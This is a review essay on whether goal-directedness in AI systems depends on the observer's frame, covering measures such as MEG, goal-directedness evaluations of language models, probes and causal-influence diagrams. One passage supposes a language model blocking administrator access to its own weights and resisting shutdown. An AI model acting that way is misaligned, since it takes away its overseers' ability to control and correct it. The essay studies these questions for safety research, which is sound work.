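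Some conversions work in only one direction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe someone who enjoys apples and oranges equally and chocolate more. We can replace each snack in the table with an enjoyment score, but we can't then recover which fruit the person ate. The two chess observers who saw only rows or only columns were in a similar position.

The larger problem is that the theory relates frames but gives no way to choose among them. Every Cartesian frame has a dual, in which the agent and the environment swap places, so the weather can be an agent that acts on a thermostat. Garrabrant says explicitly that the theory covers what an agent could do and leaves out what the agent actually does. The 2021 paper lists probability as something still to add. The researcher who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter likewise told readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside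 a neural network. Cartesian frames are therefore good evidence that choosing a boundary need not make facts about control subjective, but they give no reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat.

### Agent or device?

Prediction might supply the reason. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs x and produce outputs y, and considers two hypotheses. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent chooses outputs that serve a goal, with some mistakes. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so takes a weighted average over many of each. This gives M_d, the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, and M_g, their probability if it is an agent. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes'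 rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. They think the network that proposed moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. It responds directly to the board, but a list of its internal weights would be enormous, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

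The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it, and if it was an agent, its goal could be any one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The evidence favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there.

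The observer's assumptions can matter a great deal. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If the observer assumed that agents keep the same goal throughout, the evidence favoured a device over an agent by about a trillion to one, but if the observer allowed agents to switch goals, it favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

The frame decides the verdict here, but the choice of frame is not entirely arbitrary. The data favoured the assumption that goals can change, since the agent that could switch goals predicted the triangle's moves far better than either rival. When no switches occur, the penalty for allowing them is small, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. An observer who is unsure whether agents can change their goals therefore has good reason to allow for it.

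Evidence can also lead people whose frames differ only in their starting odds to the same verdict. Suppose each step of a system's behaviour is twice as likely if the system is an agent as if it is a device. After 20 steps, the evidence favours an agent by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 to one. A sceptic who began with odds of 1,000 to one against an agent now has odds of about 1,049 to one in favour. Someone who began at even odds is more confident, but both now think the system is probably an agent.

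### The planner inside the device

That example depends entirely on which devices the observer considers. The broadest choice is every device that a computer program could describe, with each extra bit in the program halving the device's prior weight. But Orseau and colleagues note that some of these programs are interpreters for agents. Such a program takes a description of a goal, works out the best action and outputs it. It is formally a device, but it behaves exactly as the agent would.

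If the interpreter is c bits long, anything the agent hypothesis can explain, some device can explain at a fixed extra cost of c bits. In symbols,

M_g(y | x) / M_d(y | x) ≤ 2ᶜ.

With a 10-bit interpreter, the evidence can never favour an agent by more than 1,024 to one, even after a million steps. The sceptic who began at 1,000 to one against therefore ends with odds of 1.024 to one in favour, or a probability of about 51 per cent. A real interpreter would probably be much longer, and at 100 bits the cap would be above 10³⁰ to one, too high to make much difference to this sceptic. But the length depends on the programming language, so an observer could lower the cap by choosing a language in which interpreters are short.

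Convergence on the word "agent" therefore requires limits on the allowed devices. In the grid experiments, the devices saw so little of the grid that none of them could contain a planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises programs for long running times, which lowers the probability of a device with a planner hidden inside it. This can create the opposite problem, in which everything looks like an agent because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest correcting for this by, for instance, doubling the penalty for complicated goals. That correction looks ad hoc, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one.

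Some limits are better justified than others. A thermostat has little memory and has to respond promptly, so an observer has good grounds to exclude devices that would need a warehouse of computers. The same reasoning would not exclude a hidden planner in a large AI system, which might have the resources to run one. In that case, though, the sceptic and the believer have little left to disagree about, because someone who describes the system as a device containing a goal and a program for achieving it will predict everything that someone who calls it an agent predicts. The cap on the evidence prevents them from agreeing on a label, but that agreement matters much less to a risk model than agreement about what the system will do.

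### Looking inside the system

These tests use only behaviour. A system's internal workings might reveal which goal or planner it really has, and one way to examine them is causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm that a neural network might be following, and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. If, across many such swaps, the output changes as it would if the network were following the algorithm, they conclude that the network implements it.

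Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this conclusion is uninformative if the map can be as complicated as we like. Under five assumptions, any network that performs a task fits any algorithm for that task perfectly. The assumptions include that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer can lead to every possible output. The result presumably covers planners too, in which case a chess program's internal workings would fit both the explanation that it wants to win and the explanation that it wants to lose.

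Their experiments go further than the theorem. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and has to name the person who receives it. Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched an algorithm for this task with 100 per cent accuracy in untrained networks with random weights. These networks couldn't do the task, so the match must have come from the maps.

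Restricting the maps makes a large difference. A linear map, which here can only rotate or reflect the space of internal states, came close to a perfect match only after the largest network had finished training, and its accuracy roughly followed the network's progress. Testing on new cases also helps. A complicated map did badly on sentences containing names that had not appeared while researchers were fitting it, because it had memorised details of the examples instead of finding a general feature of the network.

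The restriction to linear maps is therefore a choice of frame supported by some evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. But it also describes small networks that clearly use non-linear representations, and a dispute in neuroscience over whether linear maps permit too much or too little. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results, and they recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who find a clear non-linear variable would have to relax the restriction, so it functions as a hypothesis rather than an arbitrary convention.

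### An attempt to do without frames

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence. They object that it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not objective. The moving car is a counterexample to that inference, because its velocity relative to the road is frame-dependent but still objective. Their alternative needs a separate test. They sort systems by how they transform information and propose that belonging to the third class is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

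A Class I system has no memory, and its output R is the input I multiplied by some factor, plus noise. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation T, which can filter the input or depend on a stored state. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes in response to the system's earlier outputs:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

The thermostat is hard to place in this classification. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for any controller that switches fully on or off. Perhaps they mean that the second kind has separate thresholds for switching on and off, and so needs some memory. But they describe Class I systems as ones whose input we could recover from the output, and even a thermostat with one threshold doesn't fit that description, because a signal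 to start heating doesn't reveal whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19. Their simulated thermostat also works like a timer, since an external signal switches it at regular intervals whatever its input.

The line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as the rule. Kagan and colleagues' example of Class II is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. Its response changes over time, but they consider its transformation fixed because the equations governing the change stay the same. To make a Class III system, they add slow variables that adjust the memristor's sensitivity and offset. Fixed equations govern those variables too. If we treat the variables as part of the stored state, the adaptive memristor has memory and a fixed rule, and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues also put recurrent neural networks in Class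 III, though a trained network usually has fixed weights and a changing internal state.

This is the choice that Abel and colleagues described for adaptation, in new notation. A system's class also depends on where its boundary is drawn, because the class is that of the most complex processing the system contains. A thermostat might be in Class I or II by itself, but it would be in Class III together with an occupant who learns from cold evenings and resets the dial. Timescale matters too. Kagan and colleagues measure adaptation in windows of about four seconds, based on the ten-second cycle of their slowest input, and warn that longer windows could smooth out the effect.

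The condition may also be the wrong one for safety. A network that plays Go without learning from its moves applies a fixed transformation, so it can't be an agent on this account, however reliably it beats its opponents. A goal-directed risk model would still apply to a similar system that steered toward a dangerous outcome instead of a win.

The measurements are sound enough once the variables and the window are fixed. The simulated thermostat then responds with no delay, the ideal memristor with a small constant delay, and the adaptive memristor with a delay that grows over time. Anyone who repeats the simulations with the same settings should get the same curves, so the hierarchy provides facts about a system that are objective and relative to a frame.

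## Whether different frames agree about real AI systems

A judgment about whether a system is goal-directed can depend on the frame and still be useful if the frames worth using mostly agree. Goal-directedness has no general rule for converting between frames, as velocity does, so researchers have to check whether the frames agree about actual systems.

### What would count as agreement

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as openness to experience, which they can't measure as directly as height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their standard answer, which dates from 1955, to language models. Different tests of one trait should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with tests of something else. For goal-directedness, the most important comparison is with tests of ability. If two measures rank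 models alike only because both give more capable models higher scores, their agreement isn't evidence about goals.

The measures also need to rest on different choices and not share a bias, because measures with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. People's impressions are therefore weak evidence either way. Even if everyone in Anicker and Flaßhoff's experiment had seen ChatGPT as an agent, they might all have been responding to its fluent, human-like prose.

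Different frames won't necessarily agree about real AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank AI models. Benchmarks for the same capability consistently gave similar rankings, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For refusal, bias and safety detection, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. According to the paper, such concepts may have several dimensions, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made. Goal-directedness could easily have several dimensions too.

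Rankings can also depend on the setting. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let ten models direct their own work, first in a bare test environment and then in four public service scenarios. The models that most often produced something in the first setting also tended to do so in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was only 0.19 for how often the models read the available records, and one model's reading rate changed by 55 percentage points. An observer who took reading as the sign of purposeful work would therefore have ranked the models quite differently in the two settings.

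### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming that it is acting at random.

The observer first has to decide which variables describe the situation, which of them are the system's decisions, and which outcomes might be its goal. For every level of success the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues then work out the most random behaviour that would reach it. This assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. They choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does, and compare it with a random guess. For a single decision among N actions,

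MEG = E[log p(d)] − log(1/N),

where p(d) is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gives to the action taken, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

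A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. Reversing or rescaling the utility function never changes the score, so MEG can't distinguish a chess program that plays to win from one that plays to lose.

The observer's choice of which variables to consider as goals matters much more. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum MEG score if the observer treats the system's own actions as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the outcome the system pursues. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

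They prove one useful relation between frames. Suppose a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Its score for tomorrow's state must then be at least as high as its score for next week's. Two observers who choose different points along this chain can therefore disagree, but the one who chooses the earlier point never gets the lower score.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested two versions of the score in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. One version used the grid's built-in reward as the goal, and the other searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behavior. Both scores fell as the agent acted more randomly. In another test, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the built-in reward fell, because more ways of behaving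 would now have earned that reward. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent kept going to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming at those in particular.

The two versions therefore agreed about the effect of competence but disagreed about the effect of an easy task. The disagreement has a clear explanation, but someone who saw only one score could not have known that the two differed. None of these tests involved a language model. Computing MEG requires running many alternative policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

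### Do models use the abilities they have?

MEG tends to rise with skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it is given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

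Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices would give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm, its score is 1/2. A clumsy model can still score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts to estimate what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. In the tower task, a model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose the best blocks. Three other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this while also measuring the blocks.

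Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

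The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also roughly the same on two simpler tests that didn't require estimating the models' abilities. One measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, though the Gemini models didn't fit the order. The other counted how many measurements a model took when estimating a single height, and there only Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't fit. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not only of the task.

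This is the best evidence of convergence so far, because the measures differ in what they count and ability alone doesn't explain the rankings. But the same team designed all the tests and set them all in a simulated world of blocks. The tests could also share a bias. For example, a developer that trained its model to give short answers might also have made it measure less, plan less and give up sooner. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of training as a possible source of competing goals. They also think fully establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

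The tests used models that are now old and left out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the environment's responses. More importantly for risk models, the tests covered only goals stated in the prompt. A model that makes only a partial effort to stack blocks could still fully pursue some other goal.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

Other studies ask models to make choices in order to look for goals that the prompt didn't give them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Many models also shared preferences, such as for technical work over real estate. These shared preferences show agreement between models, not between ways of measuring them, so they don't show that different frames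 agree. But the results for more capable models suggest that descriptions in terms of preferences fit models better as they become more capable.

Part of that fit is mathematically guaranteed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its rule for picking one is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. We can therefore assign "utilities" to the options on any one menu, whatever the model is like. A better test is whether the same utilities explain its choices from other menus. The models in this study were coherent about the economic content of their options, but features with no economic relevance also affected their choices.

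Zhou and Ackerman compared two ways of finding a goal in the same models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They used these choices to infer each model's ranking of the outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the models' further choices.

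They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays, translations and abstracts for grant proposals, and described each task as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The table gives the results, along with those for three other changes to the prompt.

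| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote no better when winning would fund outcomes they ranked highly, although they could write better when asked to. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from a model's choices that it would try harder for its favourite cause. The models did respond to the sponsor in one way, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful.

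This was a direct test of whether the frames converge, and they did not. The failure may be specific to effort, since Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals. Even so, a ranking that predicts a model's choices almost perfectly is not yet evidence of a goal that the model pursues in other ways. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers elicit them.

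### Looking for the goal inside

If a model is steering toward a goal, its internal workings should contain some trace of this. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a trace in GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, as it navigated simulated grids with walls. The model's behaviour seemed goal-directed. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect its performance, and it always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But it also picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs on grids with no door to open.

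Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a model's internal activity, and used it to reconstruct a rough map of where the model seemed to represent itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best ones on this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the map. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

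The behavioural and internal evidence agree only loosely here. Some of the 58 per cent must be luck, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. The reconstructed map also explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. The probe was fairly complicated, and on grids where it recovered 76 per cent of the squares correctly, a simpler linear probe recovered only 39 per cent. This is a reason for caution, given how much Sutter and colleagues could find in random networks by using complicated mappings. Changing the model's internal activity is a stronger test than reading it. When Arghal and colleagues tried this, the model's choices changed only if they intervened on every layer at once, and they say the causal link has not yet been established.

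Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the training process instead. They reason that rewarding only a few states or steps tends to produce far-sighted behaviour. To imitate this in a language model, they trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with feedback on every token, ten random tokens or just one. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the one-token and every-token versions by their internal activity, and it correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems by how sparse their feedback had been. This is evidence that the type of training leaves a consistent trace. The trace reflects goal-directedness only if sparse feedback produces goal-directedness, an assumption they did not check against the language models' behaviour.

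Rajcic and Søgaard report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

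The experiment shows that researchers can't assume a goal has a recognisable signature in the weights, but it shows much less about large models. The networks were learning to sort points into categories, which on Bengio and colleagues' definition need not involve a goal. Raw weights are also hard to compare. We can usually reorder the units inside a network without changing what it does, so two networks that behave identically may have weights that look unrelated. Xu and Rivera avoided much of this problem by comparing the activity of models that all began as copies of the same one. Someone who ran Rajcic and Søgaard's networks on examples of both tasks could probably have told which network had learned which task.

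Even a reliable internal measure would leave open what counts as the agent. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks two models would choose, but warns that the preferences may belong to the persona a model adopts rather than to the model. If one observer treats the model as the agent and another treats the persona as the agent, they could agree about every choice the model makes as its usual assistant but disagree about what it will do when it adopts a different persona.

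### What competent behaviour reveals

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some agreement between a system's behaviour and its internal structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment. David Abel is also the first author of "Agency Is Frame-Dependent".

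In the proof, we offer the system a series of bets. Suppose a robot has a 70 per cent chance of turning a stiff door handle each time it tries. We tell it to try ten times, and to begin by pressing a red button if it is aiming for at most k successes or a blue one if it is aiming for more than k. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. At k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so it presses blue. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it presses red. Because it switches at seven out of ten, we can infer without looking inside the robot that the handle turns about 70 per cent of the time.

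Let P be the true probability of some change in the environment and P̂ the estimate recovered from the system's choices. If the system can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never below a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of n = 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07, and with 10,001 steps it is at most 0.007. Systems that can plan further ahead must therefore have learned more about how their surroundings work. The original proof covers only systems that never act randomly and can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though the estimates are less accurate for systems that act randomly.

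This result limits the freedom that McGregor and colleagues give a theorist to invent the world a system believes in. If a system can achieve many different goals in the real world, its behaviour contains accurate information about that world, whether an observer calls the system an agent or a device. The result does not apply to a thermostat, because Richens and colleagues also prove that no such information can be recovered from a system that pursues only immediate results.

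However, the theorem doesn't identify a system's own goals. The observer supplies each goal and infers what information the system has from its responses. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the system contains this information, not that it uses it to plan.

Even observers who agree about a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how well each one works. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about these patients fit everything the AI has done so far. On one, the second treatment would help 80 per cent of them and the first 20 per cent. On the other, the first would help 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent. We therefore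 can't predict from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also show that in other cases, past behaviour is enough to rule out some actions.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the problem arises earlier, when we try to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later or just stop being hungry. An experimenter can settle whether the mouse wants that particular piece by swapping the cheese, but we can always describe the goal more specifically, which raises another question of the same kind.

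This makes it hard to find the one correct description of a goal, but observers can often agree without one. For example, someone who wants to keep a mouse out of the larder doesn't need to know whether it prefers cheddar. But the details sometimes matter. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Two engineers might agree that it will resist the next login but disagree about whether its goal is to prevent this kind of access or all outside interference. They would then make different predictions about what happens when somebody unplugs the server.

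Another example puts two mice in the same grid. Each can see what the other does, so each mouse's decision depends on the other's. If one turns away from the cheese, for example, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. This mutual dependence creates a loop in the causal model, and MEG only works on models without loops. Game theory offers ways around the problem, but the observer then has to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

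The example of the two mice shows that MEG does not yet work for groups, which is a serious limitation when AI systems interact with people and with one another. It doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only the fit between a system and the model used to study it, and is therefore not objective. The moving car is a counterexample to this inference too. They are receptive to the reply that the measures are useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. That concession brings them close to the objective reading. The remaining dispute is about how many real systems offer a suitable setting.

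### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have applied MEG, Everitt and colleagues' score, and Xu and Rivera's classifier to the same models and compared the rankings. That would be the obvious test of convergence, especially if it also measured ability separately and involved teams that had not designed the scores. So far, the evidence for convergence comes mostly from simple tasks in which the prompt states the goal. Goal-directed risk models are most concerned with goals that a model might have picked up in training. For those goals, convergence is still largely an assumption, and Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against it.

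## Whether safety conclusions change with the frame

Two engineers can disagree about how goal-directed a system is and still take the same precautions. A more serious problem arises if someone draws a reasonable-looking diagram of a dangerous system and concludes from it that the system is safe. Kenton and colleagues describe cases where this could happen and propose an experimental test for agency partly to prevent it.

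### Moving the cheese

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

Their main illustration is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

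0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Heading left succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the success rates swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. Changing the ice can have the same effect. If the mouse usually slid the opposite way from where it headed, it would do better to head away from the cheese.

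The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, so the experimenter has to make the change on every trial and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, would reveal nothing about its policy.

Similar experiments can distinguish a goal from a means to it. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

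This test is stricter than asking whether a system's behaviour fits some goal. A thermostat stuck on fits the artificial goals McGregor and colleagues constructed, but it fails this test because it does the same thing whatever the boiler does. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, such experiments recover the correct diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals. The assumptions are demanding; for instance, every agent must always make the best choice available to it, and the experimenter must be able to change how each variable responds to the others.

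The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position becomes its goal. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a utility node is a variable that represents a goal.

They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings as variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is now to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

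These three descriptions are compatible and reasonable. But someone can't use the last one to ask what would happen if people started measuring temperature on a different scale, because the model has no variable for whether a reading is correct. If a frame leaves out the outcome we care about, we can't use it to derive a warning about that outcome, though the frame may not contradict such a warning.

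### An actor, a critic and a cold room

The most useful example for safety is a common design in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The critic forecasts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action on the basis of those forecasts. The action changes the state of the surroundings, which determines the reward R. The actor's score is Y, the critic's forecast for the chosen action. The critic's score is

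W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the forecast is exactly right.

Suppose a system like this controls a heater and gets more reward when the room is comfortable. The critic forecasts a reward of 8 for turning the heater on and 3 for leaving it off. The actor turns it on, the room warms up, and the reward is 7. The critic's score is −(7 − 8)² = −1, so it learns to forecast 7 next time. Someone then rewires the heater to cool the room, and turning it on earns only 2. Once the critic has learned this, the actor leaves the heater off.

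Together, the actor and the critic keep the room as comfortable as they can, but neither has a comfortable room as its goal. The actor doesn't respond to the rewiring if the critic's forecasts stay the same, and the critic scores just as well for correctly forecasting a freezing room as a warm one.

Kenton and colleagues compare three diagrams of an actor-critic system. They credit the last one in the table to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who used it in 2019 to question whether such diagrams reliably show a system's incentives.

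| Diagram | What counts as an agent | Does the system try to influence its surroundings? | Is the diagram accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The actor and the critic, separately | Existing single-agent methods can't say | Yes |
| Coarse | The whole system | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty | The critic only | No | No |

The coarse diagram leaves out the forecasts. It shows a single agent whose action changes the state of its surroundings and so brings a reward. This state lies on the path from the agent's decision to its goal, so the agent has an incentive to control that state.

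The faulty diagram looks plausible because the actor only follows the critic's advice, and so seems more like a mechanism than an agent. But in this diagram neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its goal, so the standard analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. A safety team that relied on this analysis might approve a system it should have examined further.

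An experiment can rule out the faulty diagram. This matters because the safety verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice if all three diagrams were equally good. If engineers began to reward the actor for choosing the action with the lowest forecast, the actor would learn to do so. The faulty diagram treats the actor's way of choosing as fixed, so it is wrong about this intervention and is not an admissible frame.

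The two accurate diagrams give the same predictions about what the system will do, for example when someone rewires the heater, but it is less clear that they lead to the same conclusions about safety. Kenton and colleagues say that the detailed diagram needs a new concept of incentive for several agents, and that a useful one should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. They sensibly require the new concept to give the answer they already believe is right, but this means nobody has yet derived the same safety conclusion from both diagrams. An analyst who used the detailed diagram and examined each agent separately could still miss the danger.

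### When one diagram fits two systems

The opposite problem arises when one diagram fits both a safe system and an unsafe one. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend online content will nudge people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In a 2021 paper, Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from a diagram that this system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

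Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how engineers build the model of the user. If they train it on past clicks, as is common, its predictions will reflect how people react to recommended content. The system's policy will then depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions, which suggests the system is influencing them in a goal-directed way. Everitt and his co-authors probably had a different kind of user model in mind, but their diagram doesn't show which kind.

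The safety conclusion changes here because the two systems differ in a way the frame leaves out. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing except the agents' decisions adapts to changes elsewhere in the system. Analysts can check this condition if they know to look for it.

### Including the designer

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on and make a cold room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

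Kenton and colleagues say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects, so it is not an agent by itself. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. They think the frame should often include the process that created the system when we are looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

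The two boundaries help answer different questions. Whether the pipes will freeze tonight depends on what this thermostat does, while next year's model depends on how the designers respond to complaints about pipes freezing. The predictions are compatible. But as with Kagan and colleagues' classification, a frozen policy that fails the test may still be unsafe.

The same distinction matters for systems that people can override. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose choices a human may replace. The agent can't see whether the human will override a given choice, but the best policy still depends on how overrides usually work, so training can adapt the policy to them. Someone who looked only at a single choice might wrongly conclude that the system takes no account of human control.

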